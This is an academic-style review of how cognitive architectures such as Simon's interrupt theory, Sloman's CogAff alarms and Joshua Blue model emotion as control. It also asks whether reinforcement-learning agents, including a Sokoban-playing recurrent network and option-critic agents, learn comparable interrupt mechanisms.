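# Designed emotion mechanisms in cognitive architectures and their counterparts in trained agents

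## Emotion as a state of control: background and the question

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole agent that specifies the parts of its information-processing system, what they do and how they connect. Since the 1960s, some researchers have built emotion into such designs because they see it as a form of control. On this view, emotion interrupts what an agent is doing, evaluates events by how they affect the agent's goals, or changes how the whole system runs. Developers of many current agents instead train a neural network to optimize an objective, without designing any part for emotion. Can a trained agent still develop the control functions that emotion serves in the designed ones?

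A dedicated emotion mechanism is a component that a designer adds to an agent to produce emotions or emotion-like control. The lack of one does not settle whether an agent has emotional states. One of the oldest positions in the field is that these states need no dedicated component, because they arise from mechanisms the agent needs anyway.

### Why an agent with several goals needs interrupts

The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1963 that computer programs lacked three features of human thought: it grows over time, it is intimately tied to feeling, and it serves many motives at once. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that existing programs lacked these features and set out to add the last two.

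He started from a processor that does very little at a time. He estimated that in about a tenth of a second, the processes of the human nervous system affect only a handful of the items in memory. He doubted that a more parallel design would avoid this limit. Most behaviour uses a large part of the senses and muscles together, so parallel components would have to be coordinated, and whatever coordinated them would itself work serially. A hierarchy of goals directs the processor. For example, the program for walking to a given address calls a routine for walking one block, which calls a routine for taking a step, and each routine returns control when it ends.

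Such a system can serve several goals without anything resembling emotion. A routine can stop when it succeeds, when the result is good enough, when its time runs out or when its methods fail. New goals can wait in a queue. A single goal can also include several conditions, such as a dinner that must be cooked, legally acquired and eaten with a knife and fork. The queue works as long as all the goals together need only a small share of the available time and each one arises well before its deadline, but the need to dodge a flying stone arises without that much warning.

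Simon argued that a system must have interrupts to handle needs with deadlines. He required that some processing run almost continuously alongside the current activity to notice conditions that call for a change, and that this noticing program be able to set the activity aside, whether the agent later resumes it or drops it. Interrupts can come from sudden events in the environment, bodily needs, or associations in memory, such as those that arouse anxiety. In his account, a bodily drive grows with the hours of deprivation until it crosses a threshold, when it becomes urgent and interrupts the current activity.

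Simon identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion and did not consider it a malfunction. In his example, a trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and starts a long, organised sequence of actions. Behaviour becomes disorganised when a stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the response it triggered. Simon conceded in a footnote that "emotion" covers varied phenomena, and that his theory probably does not account for some of them, such as the intense emotion that music can arouse.

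In Simon's account, practice reduces interruption. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, while a skilled cyclist runs a single program for talking while staying balanced. When something does interrupt, the skilled cyclist overcorrects less and so causes fewer new interruptions. Simon was writing about people, but his reasoning also applies to machines. An agent trained for a very long time in one environment may rarely be interrupted there, so an experimenter looking for an interrupt mechanism would do better to test the agent in unfamiliar situations.

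### Side effect or function?

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended this line of thought to machines. They described emotions as complex processes arising when motives, beliefs and percepts interact, for example when the violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives have started. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked in artificial intelligence, returned to the argument repeatedly. In a newsgroup post titled *Emotions* (Sloman, 1990), he credited Simon with the key idea that agents with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world they largely cannot predict, require mechanisms that "incidentally" can generate emotional states. A designer who builds an agent to cope with these conditions therefore also gives it the capacity for emotional states.

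The 1981 paper claimed that intelligence, in a robot with limited resources and a fast-changing environment, requires mechanisms that make emotional states possible. In these mechanisms, a fast and therefore rather stupid process (Sloman calls one kind an alarm) detects an urgent need and interrupts or modulates another process. The resulting state can easily get in the way of a sensible decision. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) complained that many readers took the paper to make the stronger claim that intelligence requires emotions. He found the same mistake in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument from the fact that frontal-lobe damage impairs both intelligence and emotion. Both could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

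The psychologists Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird accepted the picture of competing goals but thought emotion was more than a side effect. Their 1987 paper, *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, treated the mind as a set of semi-independent processors that exchange two kinds of signal. Ordinary messages have internal structure and stand for something. Emotion signals, which stand for nothing, spread through the whole system, much as a hormone does, and put it into one of a few modes.

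Each mode goes with a typical turning point in a plan. Anxiety comes when something threatens self-preservation, and the agent either stops and becomes watchful or escapes. Anger comes when something frustrates an active plan, and the agent tries harder or attacks. Sadness follows the failure of a major plan, and the agent does nothing or looks for a new one. The theory also includes modes for happiness and disgust. The signal sets the mode directly, so no central reasoning is needed to choose a response.

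Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory adds duration to the interrupt. They held that an emotion mode switches priorities and then maintains the new priority until the agent satisfies or abandons it. For example, someone watching television alone at home hears a door open. Fright interrupts the watching, and the person then stays vigilant for a while. They equated the intensity of an emotion with how much of the system the mode has taken over. Such a mode is a global control state, an internal state that changes the way many of an agent's processes run, not only its next action.

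The disagreement affects what to expect of a trained agent, because training tends to keep whatever improves the agent's score. If a lasting global mode is useful in itself, training can select for it directly. If Sloman is right, training would select for quick detection and interruption, and emotional states would be by-products, some of them harmful to the score. Evidence that an agent performs worse in an emotional state than out of it could then support his account.

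### Concepts that depend on an architecture

The everyday word "emotion" is of little use to either view because, as Sloman complained, it mixes motives, attitudes, moods and much else. The claim that intelligence needs emotion is empty if the word covers every goal and preference, and false if it covers only the disruption of one subsystem by another. Sloman proposed an architecture-based concept of emotion instead. The theorist first describes an architecture, then works out which states it can enter, and only then classifies and names them. Chemists similarly improved their concepts of kinds of matter once they had a theory of how matter is put together.

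On this approach, fear can differ between agents with different architectures, so there is no single state to test for in every agent. A person and a rabbit may both flee a wildebeest stampede, but the person's fear can have complexities that the rabbit's architecture does not support. Some emotions, such as grief and jealousy, can also persist as dispositions that appear only when there is a reminder or when competing concerns subside.

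According to Sloman, a description of an architecture has to specify the types of component, the connections between them, the forms of representation they use and their functions. The designer of a neural network chooses the layers and connections, but training determines most of the rest. Even the designer therefore has to discover a trained agent's architecture in Sloman's full sense, and the network may have an alarm mechanism that its wiring diagram doesn't show.

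Comparing such different systems requires terms that apply to an insect or a thermostat as well as a person. Sloman, working with Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz, used the terms "desire-like" and "belief-like". The function of a desire-like state is to get the system to change or preserve something, and the function of a belief-like state is to supply the information needed to do so. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the dial setting is desire-like, and the bend of the metal strip, which follows the room's temperature, is belief-like. The terms describe what a state does in the system that contains it, and using them doesn't imply that a thermostat wants warmth.

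States of both kinds can be explicit or implicit. An explicit state is a record that the system can store, inspect and remove. In a planning program with a list of goals, for example, deleting a line removes that goal. As Sloman put it, such records endure and can enter into more varied interactions with other information, over different time-scales. An implicit state is a condition of the whole system. For example, a small wheeled robot turns towards a lamp if each of its light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. Its preference for light exists only in the arrangement of sensors, wires and wheels, so there is no separate record of it to delete.

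The difference limits which emotional states are possible. Sloman observed that a desire for revenge on one individual for one act may lie dormant for long periods, and that not every species can sustain one. Something has to preserve the target and the grievance in the meantime. Good performance alone does not show whether a trained network holds a goal as a distinct pattern of activity that an experimenter can read and erase, or only has a tendency spread across its connections.

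### The vocabulary of trained agents

The trained agents in question mostly learn by reinforcement, that is, from scores. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and then gets a reward, a number that rates what happened. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, usually a probability for each available action given the agent's present information. Its value estimate is a prediction of the total reward still to come, with later rewards normally counting for less:

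$$V(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, each $r$ is a reward, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what may happen under the agent's policy, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. Because value concerns what is coming and not what has just happened, the value estimate can fall steadily as a threat approaches while the reward stays at zero.

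A recurrent agent also has a hidden state, a list of numbers that its network carries from one time step to the next and updates with each new observation. Two copies of the same agent can act differently in the same scene because their histories have left them with different hidden states. The hidden state could hold a lasting, mood-like condition, but it could also hold a memory of which corridor the agent just left, so persistence alone is poor evidence of emotion.

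A world model is a learned predictor of the environment. Given the current situation and a possible action, it estimates what will happen next, often including the reward. A world-model agent uses these predictions to compare actions before taking one, or to improve its policy by practising on imagined sequences.

End-to-end training adjusts all of an agent's parameters together to improve one objective. It calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the objective, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what the internal states should represent, but designers may still give some components a prescribed meaning. For example, they may train one output to estimate value, even though its purpose is not to model emotion. Many practical agents also train their parts against separate objectives, so they are only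 partly end-to-end.

### Three claims about emotion in an agent

Saying that a control system has emotions can mean that it has a part labelled "emotion", that its architecture can produce emotional states, or that it has learned states that play the same causal role as emotions in a designed agent. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

A variable called "fear" in an agent's code may affect nothing. Sloman warned that boxes labelled "emotion" in a theorist's description of an architecture may beg the question. Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, likewise excludes a variable that merely bears the name, and sets eight conditions for "emotion-like control". Among other things, unmet needs and emotionally tagged memories of similar situations must jointly bias the choice of a broad mode of behaviour, such as approach or flight (he calls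 these modes "policies", but not in the reinforcement-learning sense). A controller without the tagged memories fails these conditions however well it manages urgent threats, so they would rule out a trained agent that achieved a similar kind of control in another way.

The claim about capacity concerns what can occur. As Sloman pointed out, one genuine example proves it, although checking that the example fits the description may be hard. Failure to find an example proves much less, because the state may need circumstances that nobody has tried, or the architecture may permit a state that training never produces.

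Evidence about causal role has to come from inside the agent, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Sloman noted that a suitably evolved or trained system without deliberation can produce behaviour that another system achieves by deliberating. Finding that some part of the hidden state tracks danger is not enough either, because a network can carry information that none of its decisions use. A better test is clamping, in which the experimenter holds an internal variable at a chosen value and observes the effects. There is good reason to say that the variable plays the role of fear if a high value makes the agent abandon its task, attend to threats and prefer escape across many situations, and a low value prevents all this when a real threat appears. An effect on only one action in one setting would not support that conclusion.

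All three claims concern function and leave open whether the agent feels anything. Simon set feelings aside, assuming that they result from bodily arousal. In his 1990 post, Sloman held that feeling an emotion requires additional self-monitoring mechanisms. He also held that the full human range, including nausea, would require a body like ours or a simulation of its feedback. Still, he thought that a more or less disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be in a state of sorrowful disappointment over a failed mathematical discovery.

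Borotschnig makes no claim about experience either, but he proposes four design constraints meant to keep an emotion-like controller from having features that major theories associate with consciousness. One requires learning to stay within each module, so end-to-end training across modules violates it. He says that violating it would not show that an agent is conscious.

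## How an alarm interrupts other processes in CogAff

Sloman wanted theorists to describe an architecture before naming the emotions it can have, so he needed a common way of describing architectures. His group at the University of Birmingham developed one and called it CogAff, after their Cognition and Affect project. CogAff is a schema that sets out the kinds of component an agent may have without specifying which ones it must have. It includes an alarm, a fast mechanism that can interrupt or redirect many other processes at once.

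### Nine kinds of component

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, derived the schema by overlaying two divisions of an agent. One, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, separates perception, central processing and action into three columns. The other separates three layers that differ in how they process information.

In the reactive layer, detecting a state immediately triggers a response. Both the state and the response may be internal, so one reaction can set off another. In the deliberative layer, the agent represents several possible actions, evaluates them and chooses one. Sloman calls this "what if" reasoning, which also covers how the past or present might have been different. It requires a short-term memory that the agent can reuse for each possibility, and a long-term memory for generalisations about the world. The meta-management layer monitors, evaluates and to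 some extent controls the agent's internal processes, including deliberation.

Three columns and three layers give nine kinds of component. Perception and action are layered too, because each kind of central processing uses different information and issues different commands. A flash of light may be enough to trigger a reaction, while someone deciding on a route benefits from seeing that a bridge is rickety. Sloman suggested in 2004 that some high-level perception, such as seeing happiness in a face, may be linked to meta-management, which already uses concepts of internal states. Actions also vary in level, from contracting a muscle to parking a car.

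CogAff is a framework rather than a program that can be run. A designer gets a particular architecture from it by choosing some of the nine kinds of component and deciding how they connect. An insect might have only the reactive components and an alarm. Sloman places the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which several pipelines run in parallel from sensing to action, entirely in the reactive layer. In what he calls an Omega architecture, information goes up through the layers to a high-level decision-maker and commands come back down, following a path shaped roughly like the Greek letter. In H-CogAff, his own proposal for the adult human mind, all three layers work at the same time and none has total control. He offered it as a conjecture, and in 2004 he called it clearly too simple to be taken seriously as a model of a human mind.

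CogAff is such a broad schema that we can predict almost nothing about an agent's emotions just from knowing that the agent fits it. Sloman warned that two architectures with similar diagrams can turn out very different once their designers specify which way information flows and which processes run concurrently.

### From detection to disruption

An alarm helps when an agent's ordinary processing is slower than events around it. One of Sloman's examples is stepping on an unstable rock. A walker who tried to reason out how to stay upright would fall before finding an answer.

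The alarm receives inputs from many parts of the architecture. For the walker, these would include signals from the eyes, legs and organs of balance. An alarm can also receive the results of central processing, so a thought can set it off. The alarm compares its inputs with patterns that evolution or learning has made significant. It can be fast because it doesn't work out what caused the pattern or compare the consequences of different responses.

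When a pattern matches, the alarm sends control signals to many components. The walker makes a corrective movement, adrenaline surges, and attention shifts. Sloman lists freezing, fleeing, pouncing on prey and making aggressive sounds among the outward effects of alarms, and switching attention and "arousal" among the inward ones. Some of these effects interrupt a process, which may resume later, while others modulate it, so that it continues but runs differently. For example, the walker may keep walking but inspect the ground more closely. Sloman suggested that alarms produce different emotions depending on where their inputs come from, where their outputs go and what the signals make the receiving components do.

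The alarm gains speed but responds less well, because it reacts to a pattern without understanding the situation. Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), in *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, describe the same weakness in reactive processing, where simple pattern recognition produces both false alarms and misses. Broadening a pattern reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Training can improve the patterns, but the alarm still can't weigh one response against another. The compromise makes sense only because the more intelligent parts of the agent are limited. Sloman points out that if they worked faster and had more complete information, cruder mechanisms would not need to override them.

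Systems without bodies can also need alarms. In their 2005 chapter *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes*, Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz use the example of a disk ejected while a computer is writing to it. The writing program may be following its instructions correctly, but its task has become impossible. Something else has to detect the ejection and stop the write, or the program may carry on as though the data were safe. Similarly, Sloman wrote in 2001 that even software agents without bodies may need reactive mechanisms, because events inside a computer can happen quickly, as administrators fighting intruders know.

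### When a disturbance counts as an emotion

The 2005 chapter also defines emotional states in general terms. An agent is in an emotional state when a part of it whose function is to detect and respond to abnormal states has detected something and is disturbing other processes. The definition also covers cases where that part is disposed to disturb other processes but something is suppressing the disturbance.

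The requirement about function rules out many breakdowns. A flat battery stops everything a robot is doing, but it is not a mechanism for detecting trouble. A mechanism gets its function from evolution in an animal and from the designer in an engineered system. The function of a mechanism produced by training is harder to establish. An experimenter would need evidence that the mechanism was useful to the agent because it detected trouble, since training may also produce plenty of internal activity that disrupts other processes by accident.

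"Abnormal" is the vaguest word in the definition. A thermostat that turns on the heating when a room cools is handling the condition it was built for, and it doesn't interrupt any other activity. A boiler's safety cut-out, however, detects overheating and shuts off the burner, so the boiler seems to qualify if the definition applies to machines. Few people would say the boiler is afraid, so the definition is more useful for describing what a wide family of states has in common than as a test for anything close to human fear.

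The state has to affect other processes or be ready to, so detection alone isn't enough. Someone waiting for a medical result may forget about it during an hour of urgent work and become anxious again as soon as the work ends. On this definition, the person is in an emotional state for the whole hour, while a filter or a more important goal holds the disturbance back. The definition therefore covers dormant grief and jealousy, but it makes the absence of emotion hard to establish. An agent working calmly might be in a suppressed emotional state, and an experimenter would have to remove the suppression to find out.

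When a swatter comes down on a feeding fly, a mechanism in the fly detects the approaching object, and the fly stops feeding and takes off. Whether this counts as an emotional state depends on how the fly works inside. If the escape mechanism is a distinct part that overrides the fly's other activities, every requirement is met and the fly is briefly in an emotional state. If taking off is just one reaction among many, and no part has the function of detecting abnormal states, the case is weaker.

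Sloman doubted that the ordinary concept of fear is definite enough to settle whether the fly is afraid. In Ortony and colleagues' account, the reactive level also interrupts higher levels, but it contains no emotions, only "proto-affect", which assigns a positive or negative value to a stimulus. A baby who grimaces and spits out something bitter seems to dislike it, but the reactive level supplies only the negative value and the closely linked urge to expel the substance. They hold that disgust requires an interpretation at a higher level.

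Much of this disagreement is about what to call an emotion, since both sides accept that reactive mechanisms interrupt other processes. But the definition affects what an experimenter should look for. If an emotion requires interpretation, two agents could have identical alarms and only one of them could have emotions, so the experimenter would need to find evidence of interpretation as well as an alarm.

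Fear also varies in complexity. A woodlouse rolls into a ball when a finger touches it, while a fly reacts to something that hasn't touched it yet. A person may run from the same kind of threat because she understands what it could do to her. Sloman insists that this differs in many ways from an automatic escape, even when the two look alike from outside. Someone apprehensive about a risky plan fears an outcome that may never happen. In the most complex cases, a person may be unable to stop thinking about the danger, which is an example of what Sloman calls a tertiary emotion.

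Sloman allowed that a very general notion of fear might cover all these agents. It would apply to any agent with some means of registering that harm is possible and that it needs to get away from the harm or stop it. But he thought it misleading to call fear a "basic emotion" for that reason, because the notion implies no shared mechanism. The notion also includes cases that don't meet the definition of an emotional state. For example, a hiker who sees a storm forecast and calmly picks another route has detected a need to avoid harm, but no alarm has disturbed anything.

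### Primary and secondary emotions

Sloman distinguishes primary emotions, which perception triggers, from secondary emotions, which deliberation triggers. Someone startled by a bang has a primary emotion, as does an animal that freezes in terror when it sees a predator. A climber planning tomorrow's route at home has a secondary emotion if she imagines the rope breaking and feels a jolt of apprehension.

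A purely reactive agent can't have a secondary emotion because it can't represent a situation that doesn't exist and work out what would follow from it. The climber's alarm responds to such a representation, but a reactive agent's alarm can respond only to what the agent senses now and to its current internal states. Learning can make the alarm go off earlier. If a rope has creaked before each fall, the agent may come to react to the creak. That emotion is still primary because the creak is a present sound. The climber can be apprehensive about a rope she has never used on a route nobody has climbed, because she can combine things she knows into a case she hasn't met.

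Relief also requires "what if" reasoning, because it depends on comparing what happened with what nearly happened. Sloman lists both relief and apprehension as emotions with this requirement. A purely reactive fly therefore could not feel relieved at its narrow escape, whether or not we decide that it felt fear.

This argument depends on a strict meaning of "deliberative". Sloman found that some researchers used the word for any mechanism that selects between two possibilities, including a neural network in which the most active option wins. He called such networks "proto-deliberative". A fully deliberative mechanism, in his sense, compares multi-step plans and uses representations whose meaning depends on the meanings of their parts. There may be many designs between these two. For instance, an agent that predicts only one step ahead can represent a situation that isn't present, but it can't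 compare long plans. Its reaction to a bad prediction would be hard to place in either class.

Sloman called the division into primary, secondary and tertiary emotions somewhat superficial, partly because it ignores how emotions develop over time. Momentary embarrassment, for example, is very different from a humiliation that gradually affects someone's whole life.

### The dispute over an emotion component

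Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) argued in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (IBM research report RC22660) that a human-like architecture needs a mechanism whose function is to produce emotional control states, and that emotion cannot be left to arise from the other parts. They admired much of Sloman's layered design but considered it incomplete, and perhaps unworkable, without such a mechanism.

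Alvarado and colleagues' main argument is that an emotion mechanism would reduce how much a designer has to specify. Processes in different layers compete, and without a general mechanism to coordinate them, the designer must anticipate the conflicts and specify a response to each. An emotion mechanism could instead mark any situation as good or bad for the agent's goals, and as more or less urgent. Other processes could respond to those marks, so the agent could cope with situations the designer had not anticipated. Alvarado and colleagues also expected the mechanism to help the agent acquire new goals and to give its experiences meaning, because it would record which experiences had mattered.

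They accepted that Sloman was right to ask what emotion adds once a designer has specified all the links by hand, so they aimed their argument at agents that must learn those links. The argument is less decisive for end-to-end training, which they did not consider. Such training might produce the coordination without a separate emotion mechanism, and the designer still would not have to specify the links by hand.

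Sloman argued that some tertiary emotions need not involve bodily changes. Alvarado and colleagues replied that in people, guilt brings stress responses, and a conflict between beliefs and actions brings measurable arousal. This shows that the human brain and body are closely coupled, but another architecture might work differently. Their stronger objection draws on the psychologist Alice Isen's research, which shows that positive affect helps with problem-solving and learning. Alarms and conflicts over resources do not explain this well, since a good mood can make a problem easier to solve when there is no emergency for an alarm to detect.

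In Joshua Blue, the design they proposed, emotion influences processing all the time, while an alarm acts when a pattern matches. Joshua Blue stores what it learns as a network of concepts, and activation, called "interest", spreads along the connections. One manager keeps track of valence, a value that runs from negative to positive. The system as a whole has a valence, much like a mood, and each concept gets its own when the system creates it. Interest flows more strongly to concepts whose valence is close to the mood. In a negative mood, the system should therefore recall bad experiences more readily, as people do. A second manager controls arousal, which affects how widely interest spreads and how long a concept stays at the centre of processing.

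Sloman argues for the opposite view partly by analogy with a computer that runs several programs at once. When it has too little memory, it may start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited it to one program at a time would end the thrashing and also remove the benefits of running several programs, but that loss wouldn't show that the computer needed a thrashing mechanism. The analogy shows why Damasio's inference from brain damage fails, but it doesn't show that emotion is like thrashing.

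Sloman claims that an emotion can have effects, even useful ones, without a component whose function is to produce the emotion. Thrashing, for example, is a by-product, and it slows down every program on the machine. The 2005 definition requires an emotional state to disturb other processes, or to be disposed to. Sloman also wrote that many emotions, such as sexual passion and aggression in defence of a nest, have an important biological role. Alvarado and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute to him the view that an emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour.

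The designs of CogAff and Joshua Blue are closer than the dispute suggests. CogAff's alarm is a component that detects urgent situations and redirects processing, but Sloman said it could count as simply part of the reactive layer. He also said that a person may have several alarms, and mentioned spinal reflexes, the brain stem and the limbic system, a group of brain structures that includes the amygdala. Joshua Blue's designers expected secondary and tertiary emotions to emerge from the system's experience, and did not plan a component for each.

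Sloman and Alvarado and colleagues disagree about whether an agent would be worse off with fewer emotional states if it kept its goals and its ability to detect trouble. Sloman expects it could be better off. More memory and processing power reduce thrashing, and he believes people can learn to avoid emotions, often to their own benefit and that of those around them. Alvarado and colleagues expect the agent to lose flexibility, especially in new situations. They reported no results comparing Joshua Blue with and without its two managers, so their paper leaves this open. Joshua Blue's valence and arousal are more than labelled variables, because they alter processing throughout the network, but its designers were still hoping to see the richer emotions that Sloman finds missing from simpler models.

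### The parts that researchers implemented

In *SIM AGENT*, Sloman and Poli describe a toolkit that Sloman's group built for exploring these ideas. It grew out of a project to design an agent with human-like capabilities. Their analysis showed that such an agent would need several independent sources of motivation and some way to reflect on which motives to adopt, and when and how to pursue them. Because its resources would be limited, it would also need explicit control of attention. Users can build and compare many kinds of agent with the toolkit, without committing to CogAff or any other architecture. Its teaching examples include a simulated sheepdog with its sheep.

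The implementation most relevant to the dispute is the agent described in *MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997), which ran in a simulated, changing world and partially implemented an architecture for processing motives and directing attention. *MINDER1* showed that perturbance, a state in which a motive disrupts or tends to disrupt the control of attention, could emerge from the interaction of the agent's components. The result does not show that the agent had emotions in the full human sense, and the paper's subtitle calls the architecture "protoemotional". The result also does not answer the argument that a dedicated mechanism would make an agent more flexible.

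Other researchers took up parts of the scheme. By 2004, according to Sloman, it had inspired work on computer intrusion detection, agents for computer games, forensic text analysis and infant attachment. Scheutz had also been running simulations of agents with much simpler affective states. None of these projects implemented the whole scheme. In 2001 Sloman had written that the field was a long way from building a system with the full richness of H-CogAff. He added that existing AI programs did not really want anything or care whether they succeeded, and that wanting and caring as animals do seemed to require architectures that nobody had yet analysed.

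## Whether a trained network has an alarm

A network trained end to end has no component labelled "alarm", but training might still produce something that functions as one. Whether an alarm would be useful to the network depends on how its processing unfolds over time. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz argued this in their 2005 chapter using finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the output and next state for every combination of state and input. In a turnstile, for example, a coin changes the state from locked to unlocked, and a push changes it back.

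### A machine with nothing to interrupt

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a parcel when a shelf begins to tip, and an alarm halts the delivery and makes the robot reverse. The robot is then in an emotional state in the chapter's sense, because a detector of abnormal states is disturbing its other processes. The argument's first claim is that a finite-state machine could copy this behaviour. Its table would list "reverse" as the output for the state "carrying a parcel down aisle four" and the input "shelf tipping".

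The copy reaches this output differently, by moving straight from one state to the right next state. "Carrying a parcel" was only the state it was in. It had no delivery process under way to interrupt, so it has no emotional state. Since the two robots behave alike, the behaviour itself doesn't require emotion.

Complex systems still need alarms, because they run slow processes that overlap. A designer would build such a system to avoid needing so large a table. For an agent that tracks 40 independent yes-or-no conditions, the table needs rows for about a trillion combinations. A planner, a steering routine and a memory that work on many cases take far less effort to build. But these components take time to run, and a planner that started from old information will carry on with it unless something intervenes.

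One objection is that every digital computer with finite memory is a finite-state machine, including one running a CogAff agent with all its alarms. If being a finite-state machine ruled out emotion, no computer could have any. The argument therefore has to be about machines whose states contain no unfinished work. When a computer runs a planner, a half-built plan persists from one machine state to the next, and another program can suspend or delete it. The question for a trained network is whether its hidden state contains unfinished work that something else could stop.

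For many policies the answer may be no. A typical policy network puts each observation through a fixed number of layers and produces an action, always in the same time. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for the simplest recurrent network:

$$s_t = \sigma(\theta\,[o_t, s_{t-1}] + b)$$

Here $s_t$ is the new hidden state, $o_t$ is the latest observation, $s_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $\theta$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the results within a limited range. A sign of danger in $o_t$ enters the same calculation as everything else the agent observes. It doesn't have to interrupt the calculation, because the calculation starts only when the observation arrives.

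Suppose a planner needs 2 seconds to choose an action, and a hazard will strike in 0.5 seconds. Without an alarm, the planner finishes 1.5 seconds too late. An alarm that takes 50 milliseconds leaves 0.45 seconds to get out of the way. A recurrent policy that always chooses an action in 50 milliseconds leaves the same 0.45 seconds without an alarm. It may choose a poor action, but an interrupt would not make it choose any sooner.

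Now suppose the same policy needs 40 of its 50-millisecond steps to work out a good route, which is the same 2 seconds the planner took, and keeps the partial route in its hidden state. The hazard strikes after 10 steps. The policy still produces an action at every step, but the unfinished route may determine that action. Something has to make the network drop or ignore the route, so a fixed time per step does not by itself make an alarm unnecessary.

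### Plans that take shape over several steps

Some trained networks carry unfinished plans. Researchers have studied them most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most of this work concerns DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The most studied version has three layers that run three times for every move, and each pass through all three is called a "tick". The network learns only from reward and has no component designed as a world model.

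In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one kind of fact from a network's activity, to look for plans. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they held the agent still for its first five moves, the plans became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks this gave it.

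The plans also control behaviour. In levels with a short route and a long one, Bush and colleagues added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Doing this at the last layer sent the agent along the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For sending a box along the long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

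Agents of this kind perform better with extra time to plan, and sometimes take that time unprompted. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) cites a 4.7% improvement in the share of levels solved when the network receives the first observation ten times before it moves. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the network sometimes delays an irreversible move and moves in cycles for a few steps, during which its plans change 60% faster than at other times.

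An alarm in such an agent could interrupt a plan while the agent is forming it or carrying it out. Bush and colleagues came close to testing this by adding a wall across the planned route after the first move. In all five levels they illustrate, the plan shifted to another route over the next few steps. They also removed a wall partway through to open a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three of the five levels shown and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the network may represent some routes as complete and needing no further search.

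These examples were made by hand, so three out of five should not be read as a success rate. Still, the two failures suggest that the plan persists, because a network that rebuilt its plan from scratch at each move would have no old plan to keep. The response to the new wall is weaker evidence of an alarm. The network receives the current board at every move, so ordinary replanning may be enough to remove a blocked route.

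Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network stops a plan. Its hidden state consists of 96 maps of the board, which they call channels. They identified 59 as "path channels", most of which stand for movement in one direction. A high value at a square in the "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Learned weights copy the high value to the next square along, which extends the route. At a wall, the network produces a negative value instead. The same weights carry this value back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can grow.

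In one example level, a route grows backwards from a target to a junction and continues straight, because the weights for continuing are stronger than those for turning. It hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall. A negative value appears there and spreads back towards the junction. The route weakens, and the other branch replaces it and eventually connects to the box.

This learned signal resembles an alarm in that it responds to a simple pattern and stops a process under way. But it acts only on neighbouring squares of one route, while an alarm redirects many processes at once. Walls are also an ordinary part of every level, so when the network stops a route at one, it is handling a condition that training prepared it for, much as a thermostat handles a drop in temperature by turning on the heating.

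Training on Sokoban puts little pressure on an agent to develop anything more. The board changes only when the player moves, so there are no sudden threats to react to. Each step of delay loses 0.1 points, while solving the level earns 10. If this agent has no alarm, we can infer little about agents trained in environments that change on their own.

A network must also balance stopping a plan with sustaining it. On boards much larger than those used in training, Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans faded before they reached their targets. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve some of these levels. A larger factor could make things worse. In one 40-by-40 level at a factor of 1.4, the plan became stuck in a loop and the network could not backtrack.

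### Learning when to stop

Reinforcement learning has an older way of giving an agent something to interrupt: the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps, such as going to the door. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) describes its three parts: the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a termination function that gives the probability that it will end in each situation. When an option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one.

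Termination conditions can be fixed in advance. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an early improvement that changes the preset condition during planning, based on the planning results. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) instead had the agent learn its termination functions, along with the options' policies and how to choose between options. The agent needed no extra rewards or subgoals.

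The learning rule compares two values. $Q(s,o)$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent continues with option $o$ in situation $s$. $V(s)$ is the expected total if it chooses afresh. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, training lowers the chance of termination wherever the current option is worth more than a new choice. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) points out that this has the same structure as interruption, in which an agent drops an option whenever

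$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

This comparison happens during training. When the trained agent acts, the termination function is fast, like an alarm, because it turns the current situation into a probability of stopping without working out what would happen next.

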